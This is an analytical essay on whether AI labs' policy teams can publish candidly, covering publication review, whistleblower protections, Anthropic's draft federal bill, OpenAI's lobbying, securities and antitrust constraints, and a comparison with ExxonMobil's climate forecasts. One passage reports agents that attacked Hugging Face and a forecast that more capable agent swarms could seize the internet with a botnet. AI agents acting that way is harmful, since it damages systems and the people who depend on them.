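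When Anthropic launched its Institute, it promised to make full use of the Institute's inside information by "reporting candidly" on what staff were learning. An Anthropic job advertisement describes the Institute as an "externally-facing function" that will give the world new information, including about how AI is affecting the company. The research agenda is more cautious, saying that Anthropic wants to share "as much of that information as we can", which leaves the company to decide how much to share. The Institute also didn't choose its questions alone, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust and other staff contributed to the agenda.

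None of these documents gives Institute staff a right to publish over the company's objection, or explains who would settle a dispute.

| | Chooses its questions | Sees internal data | Publishes without approval | Job protection after disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, in his own newsletter | Yes | Yes, but can't reveal confidential plans | Yes | None published |
| Strategic Futures, in OpenAI's name | Ball set its main question | Through OpenAI's researchers | Apparently not | None published |
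| Anthropic Institute | Jointly with the Trust and other staff | Yes | No published right | None published |
| METR, at Anthropic | Partly | Yes | Yes, subject to redactions | Not an employee, but needs permission for future work |
| Tenured professor | Yes | No | Yes | Strong |

Employees also censor themselves, so written terms don't capture everything that limits what they publish. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 to work on Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) noted that he was speaking only for himself but had shared the post with the company's communications staff before publishing it. Someone about to start a job may find such staff's comments hard to ignore, even though sharing a draft isn't asking for permission. A researcher who moved from METR to OpenAI posted a list of opinions the day before starting, partly because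 they might be difficult to express later.

#### Has either team contradicted its company?

There is no clear public case so far of staff publishing what their company would rather not say. Ball came closest in his Harvard lecture, where he said he despised the AI industry's assumption that machines will take over, according to The Harvard Crimson. OpenAI is part of that industry, but Ball wasn't opposing a position the company had taken. Twelve days after he published the lecture on OpenAI's website, the company published its own call for people to remain in control. The open letter he signed in August was also ahead of OpenAI's policy but did not contradict it.

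In May, the Anthropic Institute promised to describe a research speed-up at the company in more detail. The company's public risk report understated that speed-up in August, which gave the Institute a good opportunity to correct the company publicly. Institute staff may have objected privately, but the public didn't learn of the understatement until METR pointed it out in November.

The lack of open disagreement is only weak evidence of censorship. Both teams are less than a year old, and companies tend to hire people who broadly agree with them. But without such disagreement, outsiders can't know whether the promises of independence would hold in a serious dispute.

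### Protections for people who disagree

Ball's disclaimer on *Intelligence Age* makes it easier for OpenAI to tolerate dissent, because readers won't mistake an employee's post for company policy. But readers can't tell from it whether anyone approved the text, and it doesn't help posts that are never published.

Anthropic also has outside trustees, the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. This makes them better placed than most managers to defend an awkward paper. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. A researcher with a blocked paper could in principle take it to a trustee, but Anthropic hasn't published a procedure for this or given the Trust an explicit power to order publication.

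Formal authority doesn't remove the pressure, either. Meyer recalls that Altman had "laid into" Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI, even though she was then on the board responsible for supervising him.

Employees also face financial pressure. Anthropic says independent evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. No employee can meet the second condition, and OpenAI's program manager on Strategic Futures would also fail the first, because the job comes with equity. Employees with shares can still be honest, but they lose money if a paper lowers the company's value.

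#### Whistleblower law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, or to prevent such reports through company policies or contracts. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

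The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update whoever uses it every month, and tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

This law would help some members of a frontier policy team. A tester would have a strong case for protection if they found that a model could help make a biological weapon and their managers ignored the result. A risk specialist who believed that a published safety report was materially misleading might also have one, because Senate Bill 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

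Senate Bill 53 would have given Cunningham very little protection. An economist usually isn't responsible for handling safety incidents, and a forecast of job losses doesn't describe a catastrophic risk as the law defines one. Even an employee who meets every condition is protected only when reporting to officials or people inside the company, not when giving the same information to a newspaper or putting it in a blog post.

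Most employees in California work "at will", meaning that a company can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. But the state forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which could protect someone who signs an open letter in their own time. That protection is much less likely to cover research they do as part of the job.

#### Agreements not to criticize

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and threatened in its paperwork to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice in May 2024. Altman apologized, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it.

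This was an improvement, and Brundage and Campbell both left after it. But they still had to keep OpenAI's secrets. Former employees can now say the company is wrong, though confidentiality agreements may prevent them from showing the data that would prove it.

Senate Bill 53 limits these agreements only where they would block a protected report. A company in California could still pay a departing economist to keep quiet about an unpublished study of unemployment, as long as the agreement broke no other law.

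Staff have some informal protection because a lab would struggle to replace many of them at once. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe employees successfully pressuring Greg Brockman. His account begins on June 1, when Kwon previewed a company post on AI policy for employees. Pressure like this can change what a company does, but it works best when many colleagues share the complaint, and an economist with one unwelcome finding may have little support. The public learned about this dispute only because a reporter obtained the messages.

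### The case for review

Some review of what labs publish is necessary because a paper on a model's hacking skill might contain a working attack, and one about users might reveal private information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

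Reviewers can also catch mistakes. Before Anthropic published its February risk report, a skeptical colleague could have noticed that the staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". Better checking would help legislators as much as it would help the company.

A company is entitled to one official position. If three OpenAI employees give a Senate aide three different opinions of a bill, the aide needs to know which one the company will defend. Having one position matters more during a lawsuit or stock offering, because opponents and investors may treat an employee's remark as a statement by the company.

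Most of these reasons justify removing a detail or adding a disclaimer, but not blocking a conclusion. A security reviewer can cut the working attack and keep the finding that the model can produce one. A disclaimer is usually enough to protect the company's official position. Commercial secrecy is the hardest case because the finding itself is sometimes the secret, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

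University researchers face a similar problem when a company funds their work. Their contracts commonly give the sponsor a month or two to look for confidential information or inventions it wants to patent, after which the researchers can publish. A lab could set a similar deadline for reviewing its frontier policy team's papers, limit reviewers to a published list of grounds for objecting, and let someone outside the team's management chain settle disputes. It could also publish how many papers its reviewers changed, delayed or stopped each year. Those figures would miss the studies that staff never dared to propose, but they could show whether bad news about jobs took longer to approve than good news.

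## When a forecast conflicts with the company's interests

A frontier policy team could publish everything it knows and still have no influence on what its company asks Congress for. Suppose the team forecasts that models due next summer will be able to attack power grids, and concludes that labs should have to prove their safeguards work before releasing such a model. That rule would delay the company's next product, and the company's lobbyists may have spent the spring arguing against similar rules.

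A forecast can conflict with the company's interests without anyone being dishonest. Under the decision rule for early preparation, a measure is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds the measure's cost divided by the loss it prevents. If a three-month delay costs the company $5 billion and would prevent an attack that does $50 billion of damage, the public should want the delay whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. But the company would bear only part of the damage. If its share, through lawsuits and lost customers, is $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile for the company only above 50 percent. At a forecast of 30 percent, a policy team weighing the public's losses would favor the delay and lobbyists weighing the company's would oppose it, even if they agreed on every number.

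The result changes if the rule also binds competitors, because much of the cost of a delay comes from customers switching to a rival. If everyone has to wait, the company might lose $1 billion instead of $5 billion, and the delay becomes worthwhile at 10 percent. A lab can therefore sincerely support a law requiring something it refuses to do alone.

### Three ways to settle it

| How the company settles the conflict | What happens inside | What outsiders may see |
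|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes the lobbying position | Executives accept the team's conclusion and tell lobbyists to ask for the rule | The company backs specific legal text that would cost it money, or drops a position it used to hold |
| The two run side by side | Researchers publish the warning while lobbyists pursue other aims | Essays and draft bills that ask for different things |
| The company softens the forecast | Reviewers remove a number, widen a range of dates or delay the paper | A public version that is milder than the private one |

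Softening a forecast is the hardest to detect, because outsiders would need to see the private version. When a forecast and a lobbying position are both public, anyone can compare them. A gap between them isn't always suspicious. A company may ask Congress for less than it wants because it thinks the rest can't pass. The gap is more suspicious when the weaker position saves the company money and isn't obviously a political necessity.

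### Anthropic's warnings and its draft bill

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He concluded that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, but said this did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast.

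Seven months earlier, in February, Anthropic had dropped a stronger promise from its safety policy. The previous version committed it to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. The Anthropic Institute defended similar reasoning in its June essay on recursive self-improvement, arguing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The Institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

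This is a reasonable argument, but a leading company could use it indefinitely, since there will nearly always be a less careful competitor. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run is evidence that it will sometimes slow down alone, though the company can end this voluntary delay whenever it likes.

Anthropic also has strong financial reasons to keep going. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It needs to grow substantially to pay for this. It could use the computers to serve more customers with existing models, but a long slowdown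 would make the commitments much riskier.

Critics point to this combination of warning and growth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, computer scientist Mark Riedl dismisses the subject as a "hype train" that all the big AI companies are boarding.

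On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead, even though they agree that its position is inconsistent. METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed supports the accusation that it is racing.

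#### What Anthropic gave Congress

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. The draft federal bill that Anthropic showed to congressional offices, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker than that proposal in several places, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

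| | Amodei's June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects | Private bodies that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Grounds for stopping one | Unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

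The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, by preventing state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

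Under the draft, labs could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators later. With state laws on frontier AI overridden, Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules.

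Hashim compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, which sets licensing requirements for evaluators. He thinks Anthropic's draft is better on companies' security, escaped models and automated research, but much weaker overall.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wrote the text because a few offices had asked what its June proposals would look like as a bill. He said it left out Amodei's ideas about pacing because they were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become policy. He also said Anthropic had copied the damage thresholds from California law and would revise the language overriding state laws. He defended a role for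 courts in blocking models, as protection against abuse, but accepted that the legal standard couldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power to block.

Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He argued that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept, and that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it in court.

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to want judges involved. The Commerce Department's export controls had taken its models offline in June, and Amodei's proposal that month had already called for protection against political favoritism. But that doesn't explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, which does nothing to protect a lab from a hostile president and would make audits cheaper and easier to pass. This provision is the best evidence in the draft that the company's commercial interests prevailed.

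In December Amodei gave his own account, which 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. He wrote that the leaked text was not even a first draft, and that he hadn't read it because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. He took responsibility for packaging it like a complete bill and for overriding too much state law. His account is hard to reconcile with what an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico in October, that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

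Amodei also described lobbying that better matched his warnings. In 2024 he had written several possible structures for California's first safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, and phoned the governor about it. He believed the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. The amendments Anthropic wanted narrowed the bill, but other large companies hated it. After Senate Bill 53 became law, Anthropic pressed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. This is his own account, and some readers objected, asking why a company's chief executive should design the laws that govern his industry.

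Anthropic has handled conflicts between its forecasts and its interests in different ways at different times. In June, after new evidence from Mythos Preview, it moved from supporting transparency laws to supporting the power to block models, so the evidence seems to have changed its position. In August it softened a public estimate of its own acceleration. In October it issued the warning and lobbied at the same time.

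By the end of November, Amodei had proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier development, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He acknowledged that a leading lab accelerates the whole field. A good test will be whether the next text Anthropic gives Congress includes those speed limits.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

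OpenAI published its federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. The company predicted that recursive self-improvement might be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade, and argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. It wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

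CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer could release it anyway after publishing the finding and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

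OpenAI's practical defense was that CAISI had to build expertise before it took on more duties. Giving an inexperienced agency a veto could go wrong. But the blueprint combined an alarming forecast with a rule that would leave the final decision to the developer, and a commercial lobbyist would probably have chosen the same rule.

By November 30, OpenAI had changed its position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The commentator Stephen Downes thought this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the first proposal, since a limit that evolves may never stop anything. The second is stricter than the June blueprint, provided that someone other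 than the developer judges the demonstration. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as one for AI labs to agree on.

Greg Brockman co-wrote the essay. He and his wife also made donations that helped make Leading the Future one of the AI industry's main super PACs. When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and politicians who supported them. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the group's backers as favoring rapid development and lighter regulation.

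OpenAI denies any corporate link to Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group speaks for it.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that this account is complete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, had advised on setting up the group. People in AI policy believed he had also picked one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated organization Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later said that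 the corporate funders "all have a say".

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. No public record shows such a payment, and Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as the company's. But OpenAI's June statement did not mention Lehane's part in founding the group, which readers need to know to judge how separate the group is from OpenAI.

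OpenAI has also given up a lobbying position that favored it. It dropped its support for the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability and endorsed Senate Bill 315, the stronger bill that Anthropic supported. Transformer reports that Build American AI then endorsed the same bill, and that Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor, Alex Bores. OpenAI changed its position after employees complained, so the change is better evidence that staff can influence the company than that a forecast did.

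A legislator could still reasonably feel they were getting conflicting messages, because Brockman helps write OpenAI's official warnings and also helps fund campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules.

### What the law lets a lab say

Some gaps between what a lab knows and what it publishes have legal causes. Three areas of US law matter most.

#### Selling shares

In late October, Anthropic made public its S-1, the document that registers shares for a stock market listing. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares before filing such a document. After filing, and until regulators declare the document effective, the company may make written offers only in forms the rules allow. Regulators count publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks these rules, buyers may be able to demand their money back.

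A company that isn't yet listed may keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, but that exemption does not cover forward-looking statements. During a listing, a lab's lawyers will therefore much prefer "our model scored 76 percent" to "our next model will score 95 percent". Unlike an essay about AI legislation, a prediction of how capable next year's product will be comes close to a sales pitch for shares.

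Companies also worry about being sued when a forecast turns out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements if the statements come with meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew they were false. The Act expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Courts may still protect a forecast that comes with specific warnings, but investors can sue over a materially misleading registration document without proving intent to deceive.

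These rules can encourage candor as well as silence, because omitting an important risk is also grounds for a lawsuit. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration document can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had repeated its understated August estimate of its research speed-up in its S-1, an investor's lawyer could have asked whether the company had omitted such facts. Anthropic instead amended the filing in November to disclose that it had met its threshold for AI research acceleration.

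However, securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. The law gives the company good reason to explain the risks to that revenue, but much less to explain what would happen to people whose work AI replaced.

#### Comparing plans with competitors

Two labs would probably forecast better if they compared their evidence, but competition law makes this risky. Courts usually judge an exchange of information by its effects, and they can also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement. If two policy teams tell each other when they expect a dangerous capability, they may also reveal when their companies plan to release new models. If both companies then delay, a customer could accuse them of colluding to restrict supply.

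An agreement to pause would be riskier still. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an illegal agreement existed. Safety might not be accepted as a defense either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competition on price would endanger the public.

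A lab that pauses alone breaks no such rule. If each lab signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend than a direct agreement between labs, though one company's failed test could still restrict another's output. A law requiring every lab to stop at a given threshold would largely remove the problem, because labs that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring.

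Both companies have asked for help with this. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and OpenAI asked in its June blueprint for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence and evaluation methods. A frontier policy team may honestly conclude that such an exemption is necessary, but companies hoping to divide up a market would also want one. Felstead proposes a narrow exemption with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. In the meantime, labs could give their forecasts separately to a government agency, which could publish only a combined range.

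#### Trade secrets

Companies lose trade secret protection for anything they publish, so a lab may have to publish a forecast's conclusion without the training results behind it. Federal law protects an employee who discloses a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected legal violation. A forecast that next year's models will be dangerous usually doesn't involve one.

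A company can share its secrets with an agency in confidence, and freedom of information law generally lets the agency withhold them from the public. Securities law also restricts private briefings for officials less than it restricts public predictions, although legislators and their aides may not trade on what they learn. The law is therefore a better explanation for a lab's vague public forecasts than for a failure to inform the government.

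### The ExxonMobil comparison

The oil company ExxonMobil is the best-studied case of a business whose scientists made forecasts that threatened its product. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) collects every known projection of global warming that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 in internal documents and peer-reviewed papers. It compares these with the temperatures that followed and with projections by academic and government scientists.

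Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched independent projections within the margin of error. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which a perfect forecast gets 100 percent and a forecast of no warming gets zero. The company's models averaged 67 to 75 percent, about the same as independent models.

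ExxonMobil's public statements stressed how uncertain climate models were. A study by Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80 percent of the company's internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12 percent of its paid opinion pieces in *The New York Times*. ExxonMobil disputes the conclusion that it misled the public.

ExxonMobil's record shows that a company can forecast well, let its scientists publish in journals, and still advocate dishonestly. Its researchers' papers were public, but its advertisements reached far more people. An AI lab's policy team could similarly publish careful research while the lab's lobbyists or its executives' super PACs gave legislators a different impression.

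The comparison is much weaker in other ways. ExxonMobil publicly played down a danger that its scientists had identified, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly warned about their own products. The closest known equivalent at an AI lab is a far smaller difference, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Forecasts of dangerous AI also help to sell AI because they imply that the product is powerful, while forecasts of global warming did not help to sell gasoline.

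The public also didn't depend on ExxonMobil to learn the truth about warming, because university and government scientists could forecast it as well as the company could. Outsiders know much less about unreleased AI models, and they would have far less time to discover a deception, since a lab's forecast may concern next summer rather than the decades that ExxonMobil's covered.

Nobody could yet repeat the study on an AI lab. Supran and colleagues had internal documents going back to the 1970s and a temperature record to check them against. Researchers studying a lab would need its private forecasts, with dates and probabilities, and a measure of AI capability that stayed the same for several years. A lab that gave an embedded evaluator its forecasts to score could also provide a record of what its lobbyists were requesting at the time, and agree to publish both after two years.
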